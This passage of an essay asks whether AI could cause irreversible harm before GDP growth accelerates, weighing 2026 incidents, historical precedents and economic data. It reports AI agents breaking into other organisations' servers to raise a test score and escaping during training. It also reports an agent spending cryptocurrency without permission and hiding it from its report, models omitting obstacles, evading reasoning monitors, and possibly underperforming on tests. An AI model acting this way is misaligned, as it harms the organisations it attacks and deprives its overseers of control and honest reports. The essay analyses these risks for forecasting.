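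Anthropic's case took about as long to become public. Its break-ins also happened during testing, and CTech, citing Reuters, reports that they dated back to April. The Hugging Face attack became public much sooner because the victim was a technology company that detected the intrusion itself. That short delay is therefore a poor guide to how long disclosure would take if an AI broke into an organisation with weaker security, or did something harmful that had no obvious victim.

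These four delays probably also understate the typical delay, because the table includes only incidents that somebody has disclosed. IBTimes UK reports California's claim that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but told investigators about more than 80. If both numbers are right, the public did not know about roughly two thirds of the incidents in mid-November. Those undisclosed incidents may not have been serious, and the figure of 80 does not refer to successful attacks. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that every major AI lab had identified the same problem and that the lawsuit appeared to single out one company.

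Organisations affected by an incident can learn of it before the public does. By 1 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Each could then check its own systems but could not see how its case related to the others.

Disclosure can also be too vague to act on. Fortune (2026) noted on 24 July that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had published the exact date of the attack. OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, published an independent analysis the same day, but Fortune reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July. That period excludes the signs from May and June, which matter most for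 estimating warning time.

OpenAI took one day to publish its worrying test result for Astra, much less time than it took to disclose the incidents. The company had planned the test and knew what result to look for, whereas it first had to discover the incidents. Capability tests may therefore warn outsiders earlier than accidents do, if developers run the tests and publish the results.

### Systems used before release

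OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the July attack, and only a few staff used it for research. Customers could not have noticed its behaviour, and a law that required safety tests only before public release would not have applied to it.

A model may also be more dangerous inside the company than after release. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure its models' full hacking ability. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model breaks into surrounding infrastructure during such an evaluation. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and tools used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also says its production monitoring would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. These claims are plausible, but they are OpenAI's own, and they are mostly reassuring about released products.

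Kokotajlo's order of events is more likely if developers use models internally before releasing them. A model that only its developer uses can speed up AI research and attack other organisations, but it adds almost nothing to GDP. If a developer keeps a model to itself for four months, the rest of the economy starts adopting it four months late, but the time to the point of no return still starts when the model first exists.

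OpenAI has since tightened its internal rules. Its system card (safety report) for GPT-6 Astra lists stricter isolation, an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, and monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning. In November, Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI would also give four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. This could help outsiders learn of a danger sooner. However, Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

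Some internal dangers might produce no incident. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the risks that OpenAI considers for models that help with AI research. A model could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. Such work could look ordinary and do no immediate harm, but still weaken the safety measures for later models. Part of the time before the point of no return would then pass without a visible incident to investigate. Research agents could also obtain credentials or a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it.

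### Why biology may take longer

The evidence on biological weapons is less alarming so far. In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models, and there was no significant difference between the groups on the main outcome. But those models were already old by late 2026, and a trial of that size could easily miss a moderate effect. If 10% of people succeeded without AI and 20% with it, a trial with 153 people split into two equal groups would find a statistically significant difference only about 40% of the time.

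Newer models know more, but their developers still judge them better at helping with known methods than at creating something new. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the models had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. It also warned that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November, OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 models Critical for hacking but only High for biology and chemistry, and began preparing for a model that reaches Critical in those areas too.

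One reason for the difference is that making a pathogen requires slow laboratory work. In a hypothetical harmful project with four months of planning and eight months of laboratory work, an AI that made the planning instantaneous would shorten the project by only a third. The remaining eight months would also give the authorities a chance to notice purchases or accidents.

However, a biological threat does not always come with more warning. Once someone has released a contagious pathogen, the point of no return may pass before the first patient sees a doctor. The physical steps between the capability and the release take time, but that time helps only if somebody knows that the capability exists. An AI that directs automated laboratories could shorten this delay but not remove it.

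Test results for biology are also getting harder to interpret. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the newer model recognised some of the tests and, deliberately or not, did worse on them than it could have. Differences between the tests could also explain the mixed results. If Mowshowitz is right, the official biology level could lag behind what the model can do.

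### What the pauses achieved

The strongest evidence against a short warning is OpenAI's response to the July attack. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. It kept a large training run on hold until 28 August, when it had new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and Astra's early test results as reasons for stronger safeguards. Since test results were one of the reasons, developers may not always need an accident before they slow down.

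OpenAI also withheld a model. At the end of September, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company had pulled the planned release of GPT-6.1. But seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and by 25 November paying customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026). Astra is at the Critical level for hacking and is the first model OpenAI has released at its High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI compares the model's effect on research to giving every researcher a very capable assistant engineer.

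Two-week pauses hardly affect the order of events. In the worked example with five further systems, the point of no return came 13 months before faster growth, so it would take 28 such pauses to close the gap. A pause is more useful for fixing a known weakness. On 20 September, according to California's complaint, another agent escaped during a training run, and OpenAI detected it within minutes, compared with nine days in July. But the run did not stop automatically, and it continued for two hours until human reviewers intervened. The July agents took control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours, so two hours is a considerable improvement, but a faster attacker could still do a lot of damage in that time.

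The year's events fit the first half of Kokotajlo's scenario, since AI became dangerous at hacking while GDP showed nothing unusual. They are good evidence against the view that AI can't be dangerous until it has transformed the economy, but weak evidence about whether a point of no return will come before growth accelerates. Someone who expects growth to accelerate first could also have predicted that hacking would improve early, because AI can practise it on a computer. None of the incidents was irreversible, and nobody has shown that hacking ability alone could cause a point of no return.

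The incidents are stronger evidence about whether there will be warning before a catastrophe. They frightened people, led to pauses and a lawsuit, and came before any catastrophe. But future systems may give less warning. The July agents were trying to get a better test score, and investigators could find records of thousands of their messages and actions. An AI trying to do lasting harm would have a reason to avoid attention until it was likely to succeed.

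There are already some smaller signs of this. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. None of this establishes an intention to deceive, but it does make good test results less reassuring. One such result came in September, when Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems in a simulation where GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the July attack, had tried 56% of the time.

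## Historical cases of late growth

AI has not yet caused irreversible harm, but some peoples have lost control of their future to others with better ships or weapons. Economists have rough estimates of economic output at the time, so these cases can show whether such losses came before growth accelerated. The history of electricity and computers can show how long useful inventions take to raise output.

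### European conquest

Kokotajlo's main precedent is the European conquest of much of the world. Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ports and forts lined the coasts of Africa and Asia. Kokotajlo argues that in the year 1000 it was unclear which part of the world, if any, would dominate the others. By 1700 it was fairly clear that Europe would, and non-Europeans could do little to change that. Yet world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and growth rose steeply only around 1850.

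Christiano once said a slow takeoff would be like the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would take between 18 months and 15 years. Kokotajlo concludes that even in a slow takeoff, something like the colonial conquests could happen before growth picks up.

In the discussion of the essay, a reader used population figures to argue that growth was already exceptional by 1700. Population is a reasonable substitute for output in farming societies, where most extra food went to feeding more people. Kokotajlo replied with estimates of world output that end in 1700, and the last column of the table uses them.

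| Period | UK population, growth per year | Spanish population | World population | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 0.27% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% | – |

These rates are tiny by modern standards, but the reader pointed out that even 0.14% a year was fast for the time. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, whereas the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo answered that world output had grown faster than 0.14% a year in several centuries. An observer before 1700 could therefore have dismissed the faster growth as noise or recovery from earlier disasters.

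Kokotajlo's own figures support the reader. For AI, he counts growth as accelerated once it reaches about three times its customary rate. World output grew 2.6 times as fast between 1500 and 1700 as in the five centuries before. From 1650 to 1700 it grew four times as fast, at 0.40% a year, though this followed a slow half-century. By that standard, growth accelerated around 1700 rather than 1850, and he thinks the point of no return had already passed by about then. He conceded that the case is weaker evidence of a gap between the two events than he had thought. In a later review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he wrote that he also took seriously an objection Christiano had to the precedent.

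If we use GDP in the leading country instead, as Kokotajlo prefers, the result depends on which country was leading. Britain's population growth nearly tripled after 1500. Spain conquered Mexico and Peru, but its own population grew hardly any faster than before. Spain's output may have grown faster than its population, but these figures suggest that a great power could conquer much of a continent without a boom at home.

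The date of the point of no return is also in dispute. In *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman (2019) argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. In his account, disease helped them expand in the Americas, they deferred to strong states in Asia and Africa, and they ruled the seas mainly because those states took little interest in naval war. Disease doesn't explain the Portuguese successes in the Indian Ocean. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized several strategic ports there by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, though holding these ports fell far short of controlling India or China.

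As in Kokotajlo's definition, the point of no return depends on whose influence we mean. The Aztecs passed theirs around 1520, before growth had clearly accelerated anywhere. If Sharman is right, the large Asian states had not yet reached theirs in 1700, when Britain was already growing unusually fast. The conquests are therefore good evidence that a society can lose control of its future while world output looks normal, but they don't show that loss of control usually comes before growth accelerates.

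Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, which has no obvious counterpart to an AI that pursues the wrong goals. He also suggests that computers and the internet might correspond to the ships, and AI to the steam engine, in which case the period of conquest would already be under way. The figures are uncertain too. *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts*, a contribution to a debate among historians, warns against taking estimates of GDP per person before 1850 too much at face value.

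### Has output ever jumped?

Kokotajlo's search for sudden doublings of world output, published as *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020), covers a longer period. It uses estimates from Wikipedia, most of which come from a 1998 dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, Kokotajlo measured how long output had taken to double, then checked whether an earlier doubling, completed before that one began, had taken at most four times as long. If none had, the growth was more sudden than a slow takeoff as Christiano defines it.

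The only two failures were the doublings of 10,000–4000 BC and 4000–3000 BC. Output had probably never doubled within 24,000 years before 10,000 BC, but this is an extrapolation from very few records. In the 15,000 years before that date, output grew by a third of what a doubling required, so at a constant pace a doubling would have taken 45,000 years.

The three centuries after 1300 nearly failed as well. Output doubled during them, though it had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. It had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 but then fell, so part of the growth after 1300 was recovery.

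The ancient exceptions could easily be errors. Farming began around 9000 BC. If output in 8000 BC was still about the same as in 10,000 BC, then it doubled in the 4,000 years before 4000 BC, and the later exception is no longer an exception. AI Impacts also warns that its spreadsheet is "temporarily wrong", which makes the result harder to check.

The industrial revolution was gradual by Christiano's definition. This is some evidence that output growth usually picks up noticeably before it becomes very fast. But the Aztec and Inca empires were destroyed during the same long, gradual acceleration, so a society could be conquered during a slow takeoff.

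### Electricity in the factory

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* dates the first commercial power station to 1882. Electricity overtook steam as the main source of power in American industry only around 1920. Paul David (1990) reports that 3% of American homes used electric light in 1899. Electric motors then supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machines, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. David suggests that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", echoing the economist Robert Solow's remark about computers.

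Part of the reason was the layout of factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single steam engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and the machines had to stand in rows alongside the shafts. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

The earliest electric factories kept this arrangement and replaced only the engine. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old belts and shafts. This let the mill use water power from a dam upriver, but the shafts still lost energy to friction and the machines still stood in fixed rows. For plants that needed a lot of power, steam was often still cheaper. The larger gains came after manufacturers put separate motors on small groups of machines, and eventually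 on single machines, and organised their factories better. A few older plants kept the shafts until the 1960s.

Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. Between 1919 and 1929, factory output rose by 64% while hours worked fell by 5%. Electricity was only one of the causes, but Devine argues that it went together with better factory organisation.

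Even then, the economy as a whole did not accelerate. By Devine's figures, US gross national product, a measure similar to GDP, grew by 3.3% a year from 1890 to 1920 and by 2.9% a year from 1920 to 1930. The start of the Depression lowers the second figure, but growth did not come close to doubling, let alone tripling. Steam had also contributed little each year. Inference Magazine puts its contribution to productivity growth at 0.2% a year for 20 years and 0.38% a year for the next 20.

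We can compare electricity with the growth delay in Kokotajlo's scenario. The first reliable motors of more than one horsepower appeared in 1885, 34 years before productivity growth in factories picked up. In the worked example with five further AI systems, the point of no return came after 23 months. To raise growth by then, AI would have to spread about 18 times as fast as electric motors did. This is conceivable, because a firm can start using AI on computers it already owns. But the slow part of electrification was working out how to reorganise the factory, and delivering the technology faster does not by itself speed that up.

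### Computers and the productivity J-curve

Computers took less time to affect productivity statistics, but still decades. The microprocessor went on sale in 1971, and Inference Magazine dates the effect to the mid-1990s. Commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett quoted a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that a major new technology may at first reduce output because firms have to restructure before they benefit. Kokotajlo called this an excellent point.

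Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that measurement problems can also make productivity growth appear late. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the economy, also have to invest in new processes, products, business models and skills, which are hard to see. Statisticians count the wages firms pay for this work as a cost, but often don't count the resulting process as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first. It later grows too fast, when the firm produces more using an asset that was never in the accounts. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, which gives the curve its J shape.

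Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and the firm assigns 10 of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%. If the redesign is worth as much as the lost units, the firm's total production hasn't changed. When the 10 workers return and the firm produces 110 units, measured productivity rises by 22%, although total production, including the redesign, has risen by only 10%.

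For computers, the mismeasurement was large in total but small in any single year. In the 2018 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, was 11.3% above the official US figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. By that estimate, the official figures missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year over those 13 years.

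An error of that size could hide the beginning of an acceleration, but not a rise from 3% to 9%. To hide six percentage points, the uncounted investment would have to grow by about 6% of GDP every year, and after three years it would amount to 18% of GDP. The J-curve is therefore a minor reason to expect GDP to respond late. The time firms need to reorganise matters more, because they actually produce less than they could during that time.

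### The atomic bomb

In all these cases, technology affected growth by changing how people worked or traded, but a weapon can matter without doing either. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan less than seven years later, in August 1945. The first nuclear power station to supply a public electricity grid opened near Moscow in 1954. Nuclear power has never produced more than a modest share of the world's electricity, and other kinds of power station could have produced most of that instead.

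The effect on growth is too small to see. In Devine's figures, US output grew by about 3.5% a year between 1950 and 1980, compared with 3.2% between 1890 and 1930, and many other things changed between those periods. Output did grow by about 10% a year during World War II, faster than Kokotajlo's threshold. But that boom came from war production in general and had almost no connection to the new weapon, so GDP would have been a poor way to detect it. Output in 1950 was lower than in 1945.

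Kokotajlo makes the same point using present-day weapons. He writes that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could accelerate world growth. The number is doubtful, because he doesn't list the actors and only nine states have nuclear weapons. He also assumes that each actor could cause a catastrophe on that scale, which is doubtful too. The contrast is still sound, because one working device can destroy a city, while raising world growth requires changes in millions of firms.

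The bomb also shows that some experts can have much more warning than the public. Physicists in many countries read about fission in early 1939, and some soon realised it might lead to a bomb, which gave them more than six years of warning. Because the project to build it was secret, most people learned that atomic bombs existed only after one had destroyed Hiroshima.

The bomb has two weaknesses as evidence for Kokotajlo's order. It did not cause a point of no return for humanity, since people have so far been able to prevent a nuclear war. Making the uranium and plutonium also took huge factories, which are much harder to hide or copy than software. But we can infer little from the lack of a worse example, because nobody would be here to study an earlier technology that had wiped out humanity.

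### People did the research

None of these technologies did much to speed up its own improvement. People had to design better ships, and engineers had to work out how to use electric motors one factory at a time. Computers come closest, because engineers have long used them to design new chips, but people still did most of the thinking.

How long electricity and computers took to raise economic growth is therefore a better guide to AI than how quickly those technologies improved. But AI may take less time because, as Scott Alexander expects, it could speed up its own adoption, which steam engines and dynamos could not do.

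Inference Magazine expects AI to take over AI research eventually, but expects a shortage of computing power for experiments to limit the gains. It forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual economic growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. An extra 3 points would be about eight times the largest annual contribution it attributes to steam, but would raise world growth only to about 6%, still below Kokotajlo's threshold.

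## AI in today's economic statistics

By late November 2026, official statistics showed nothing like the boost to growth that Inference Magazine forecasts. US output grew by about 2.3% in the year to September, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected world output to grow by 3.1% in 2026, close to its usual rate. AI affected these figures mainly through companies' heavy spending on data centres and chips.

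### Growth in 2026

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP, reports each quarter's growth as an annual rate, which is how much GDP would grow in a full year at that pace. The first estimates in the table come from a series of releases ending with BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The latest figures for the first and last quarters come from Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

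| Quarter | First estimate | Latest estimate | Revision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 1.4% | 0.2% | −1.2 |
| January–March 2026 | 2.0% | 2.5% | +0.5 |
| April–June 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% | +0.7 |
| July–September 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% | +0.9 |

A quarter of 4.3% growth may not be the start of an acceleration. BEA also estimated growth of 4.4% for the third quarter of 2025, and growth almost stopped in the next quarter.

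The latest growth figure is probably not a statistical accident. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that a separate calculation, which adds up incomes instead of production, gave 4.4%. However, the upward revision to investment came mostly from new data on software prices. Statisticians divide spending by a price index to get real output, so if prices turn out to have risen less than they thought, their estimate of real output rises even if spending hasn't changed.

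The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) projected world growth of 3.2% for 2025. A year later the IMF put 2025 growth at 3.5% and forecast a slowdown to 3.1% in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). War in the Middle East had raised oil prices by then, and Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026) reported in April that the 2026 forecast would have been 3.4% without the war. If AI had added 0.3 percentage points to world growth in 2026, the war could have cancelled the whole gain.

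The total also hides large differences between countries. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the IMF as writing that the world economy is "not simply slowing or accelerating". Growth is moving towards countries that benefit from demand for AI and away from those the war has hit hardest.

### Data centres count before they are useful

GDP includes a data centre when it is built, whether or not it is ever put to good use. In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, Rubinton and Patro (2026) find that AI is already affecting US GDP through investment, while economists still debate how it will affect productivity.

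Only domestic production counts towards a country's GDP. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on an American data centre, with $4 billion going to construction and $6 billion to servers from Taiwan. Investment rises by $10 billion, statisticians subtract the $6 billion of imports, and US GDP rises by $4 billion. The subtraction only removes foreign production that the investment figure had included, so the servers don't shrink the American economy, although a headline such as Semafor's *AI-related imports prove to be drag on US growth* (2026) can give that impression. The servers count in Taiwan's GDP, so world GDP rises by the full $10 billion.

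Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026) reports that almost two thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware comes from Taiwan and South Korea. US GDP leaves out most of that production, even when American companies pay for it. This is a drawback of Kokotajlo's preferred measure, GDP in the most technologically advanced countries.

BEA has no separate category for AI, so economists estimate AI spending by combining categories that contain a lot of it. In a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) add up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), they estimate that this spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, roughly a third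 of the 2.1% growth BEA reported at the time.

AI investment's net contribution to U.S. growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter because imports sometimes rise sharply. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, so the net contribution was close to zero, excluding the construction of data centres and power stations. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, puts the contribution to recent growth much higher, at 1.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

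None of these figures measures how much slower the economy would have grown without AI. They include some ordinary office computers and software, and they don't subtract investment that AI has displaced. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that the displacement is substantial. It cites reports of businesses that can't find construction workers, and notes that investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. If a crew builds a data centre instead of a warehouse, the data centre counts as a contribution from AI, but GDP may be no higher.

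On the other hand, AI has raised share prices, and people who feel richer spend more. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that US growth would be about two thirds of a percentage point lower if real household wealth stayed flat in 2026. A fall of about 7% in share prices between June and December would keep wealth flat.

Spending on data centres raises growth only while that spending is rising. Suppose US companies spend $300 billion more on AI equipment and buildings this year than last year, and half of the increase goes to imports. The other $150 billion adds about 0.5 percentage points to growth in a $31 trillion economy. If they keep spending at the new level next year, GDP keeps the gain but the spending adds nothing further to growth. If they return to the old level, growth is about half a point lower.

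Companies also have to continue much of this spending just to keep their equipment up to date. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) describes how each generation of equipment is much cheaper and more powerful than the last, but companies benefit only if they keep buying. GDP does not subtract the value that old chips lose.

To raise US growth from 3% to 9% through investment alone, the domestic part of AI spending would have to increase by about $1.9 trillion in the first year and by even more in the next. A construction boom could speed up growth for a year or two, but the lasting acceleration in Kokotajlo's scenario requires AI to do much of the economy's work or to make people much more productive at it.

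### From capability to output

Rubinton and Patro report that 55% of Americans and 37% of American workers used generative AI in August 2025. Use among businesses is lower. The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. If it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in early 2031.

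That projection may be too slow, since adoption of a new technology often speeds up after the first few years. Larger firms are also more likely to use AI than smaller ones, so the firms that use it probably produce more than 22% of output.

However, the survey doesn't measure how much a firm uses AI. Soto and colleagues cite other surveys in which many firms report using AI but use it only lightly. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues (2026), about nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment.

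Even heavy use of AI can have only a modest effect on output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. One possible reason is that coding is only part of the work. If coding took up 36% of the work on a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while the rest took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. Some of the extra code may also be worth little.

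Soto and colleagues look for an effect of AI on labour productivity (output per hour of work). They group industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity seems to grow faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, than in the least exposed, which includes construction and hotels. But the trend in each group has been fairly steady, so the gap in growth rates could easily have nothing to do with AI. A widening gap would be better evidence, though even that could have other causes.

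Statistics can also miss real gains, partly because of the J-curve and partly because statisticians often infer a service industry's output from its revenue. Suppose law firms use AI to draft contracts in half the time, and competition forces them to halve their prices. They produce as many contracts as before but earn half as much from them. If the price index doesn't capture the fall in prices, the statistics will show output falling by half.

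AI could already have raised output by an amount too small to detect. For example, suppose the firms that use AI produce half of all output, AI helps with a fifth of their work, and it lets them produce 20% more in that fifth. Total output would then be 2% higher. If the gain built up over three years, it would have added about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, which is less than the average revision in the table of US growth.

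### How long an acceleration takes to detect

Growth varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of annual growth, and the years are independent, average growth over $n$ years has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. By a common rule of thumb, a lasting rise of $\Delta$ percentage points stands out from the noise once it is at least two standard errors. This takes

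$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

years. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a rise of 2 points takes two and a quarter years to stand out, and a rise of 1 point takes nine.

Recent US growth gives a lower standard deviation. The annualised rates for the seven quarters from January 2025 to September 2026 were 0.1%, 4.0%, 4.4%, 0.2%, 2.5%, 2.2% and 4.3%, using BEA's April 2026 estimate for the third. Their standard deviation is 1.8 points. Averaging four independent quarters halves it, to 0.9 points for a full year. This is probably too low for the long run, because seven quarters is a short period and this one had no recession. The table therefore also shows results for 1.5 and 2 points.

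| Lasting rise in annual growth | Standard deviation 0.9 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3.2 years | 9 years | 16 years |
| 2 points | 10 months | 27 months | 4 years |
| 6 points (from 3% to 9%) | 1 month | 3 months | 5 months |

These times assume that we know the old growth rate exactly. They also give only an even chance of detection, because random variation will make the measured rise smaller than the true rise half the time. For a chance of about 84%, the true rise must be three standard errors, which takes 2.25 times as long. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a rise of 2 points would then take about five years to detect.

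A jump to 9% growth, the rate Kokotajlo mentioned, would be obvious within the first quarter or two despite the noise in GDP data. If GDP gives no warning, it will mainly be because firms are slow to use AI.

Noise matters more at the beginning of a gradual acceleration. In the earlier calculation in which AI output triples every year, growth was 5.6% four years before the first year in which output doubled, and 10% three years before. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 5.6% is not quite far enough above 3% to stand out, but 10% clearly is.

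A smaller rise in growth could easily become clear only after the point of no return. In the worked example with five further systems, that point came 23 months after the first AI able to raise growth appeared. Even if that AI had raised growth by 2 points on the day it appeared, the rise would not have stood out until month 27, again assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With the lower standard deviation of 0.9 points, it would have stood out in month 10.

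Publication delays usually add about a month to these times, though BEA's first estimate for the last quarter of 2025 took seven weeks. After revision, the latest estimates for the past four quarters differ from the first ones by 0.8 points on average. If we treat revisions as additional random noise, they add about two months to the time needed to detect a 2-point rise, and about nine months for a 1-point rise.

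World figures settle even more slowly. The IMF put growth in 2025 at 3.4% in April 2026, and raised it to 3.5% by October.

### Revenue, share prices and chip spending

AI companies' revenue shows the spread of AI much sooner. The forecasts discussed earlier started from revenue of about $20 billion for leading AI companies in late 2025, or about 0.02% of world output, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, revenue would be about $80 billion in late 2026, or 0.08% of world output. Twice that would still be only 0.16%.

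Revenue that grows 4.1-fold a year doubles about every six months, so an observer could recognise the trend within a few quarters. The extra revenue in the first year, about $60 billion, would add at most 0.06 percentage points to world GDP growth, and less if most customers are businesses, since GDP counts only final products. Detecting a change of that size would take more than 2,000 years of GDP data, according to the formula above with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

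An observer could still have inferred from revenue growth that customers were rapidly finding more uses for AI, or at least paying more for it. They could also have estimated roughly when to expect larger effects, since the leading companies' revenue would reach 1% of world output in the autumn of 2028 if the same trend continued. They could not have inferred either from GDP up to 2026.

AI companies' revenue comes from the systems they sell, and the most dangerous systems may not be for sale. The main model in the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, earned nothing from customers. A developer could also move chips from serving customers to research, which would slow its revenue growth just as its research accelerated. So although revenue is a good early indicator of faster GDP growth, it is a much weaker indicator of an approaching point of no return.

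Share prices respond to news within minutes. Soto and colleagues contrast financial markets, which react strongly to news about AI, with output and employment data, which so far show few signs of a broad transformation. But it is hard to tell what investors are reacting to, because share prices can fall sharply even when AI has not become less capable. On 13 October 2026, for example, South Korea's main share index fell by 5.5% during a sell-off of AI-related shares across Asia, The Korea Times reports.

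Prices also depend on interest rates, competition and regulation, and investors may expect AI to be very useful without expecting any one company to make much money from it. Investors have little financial reason to look for signs of a catastrophe, because one who correctly predicted that people would soon lose control of AI might never be able to spend the profits.

Chip spending is harder to attribute to a change of mood, because companies have to pay for the equipment. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that US investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to the first estimate. The National Memo reports that prices of computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 13.1%, after falling for decades until the AI boom. Demand has evidently grown faster than supply, but prices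 alone don't show whether the extra demand comes from customers or from AI research.

Some related figures come out more often than GDP. The Census Bureau publishes monthly data on the construction of data centres, which companies must build before installing the computers. Soto and colleagues also suggest following the export prices of South Korean memory chips, since two Korean companies supply about 70% of the world's main type of computer memory. These figures would help an observer see a hardware boom coming several months before the new computers were in use.

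These statistics would be much less helpful if the danger came mainly from better software, because a developer's research could then speed up several-fold without any new orders for chips. The developer's earlier purchases would already be in the statistics, along with those of every other company that had bought the same chips to answer customers' questions.
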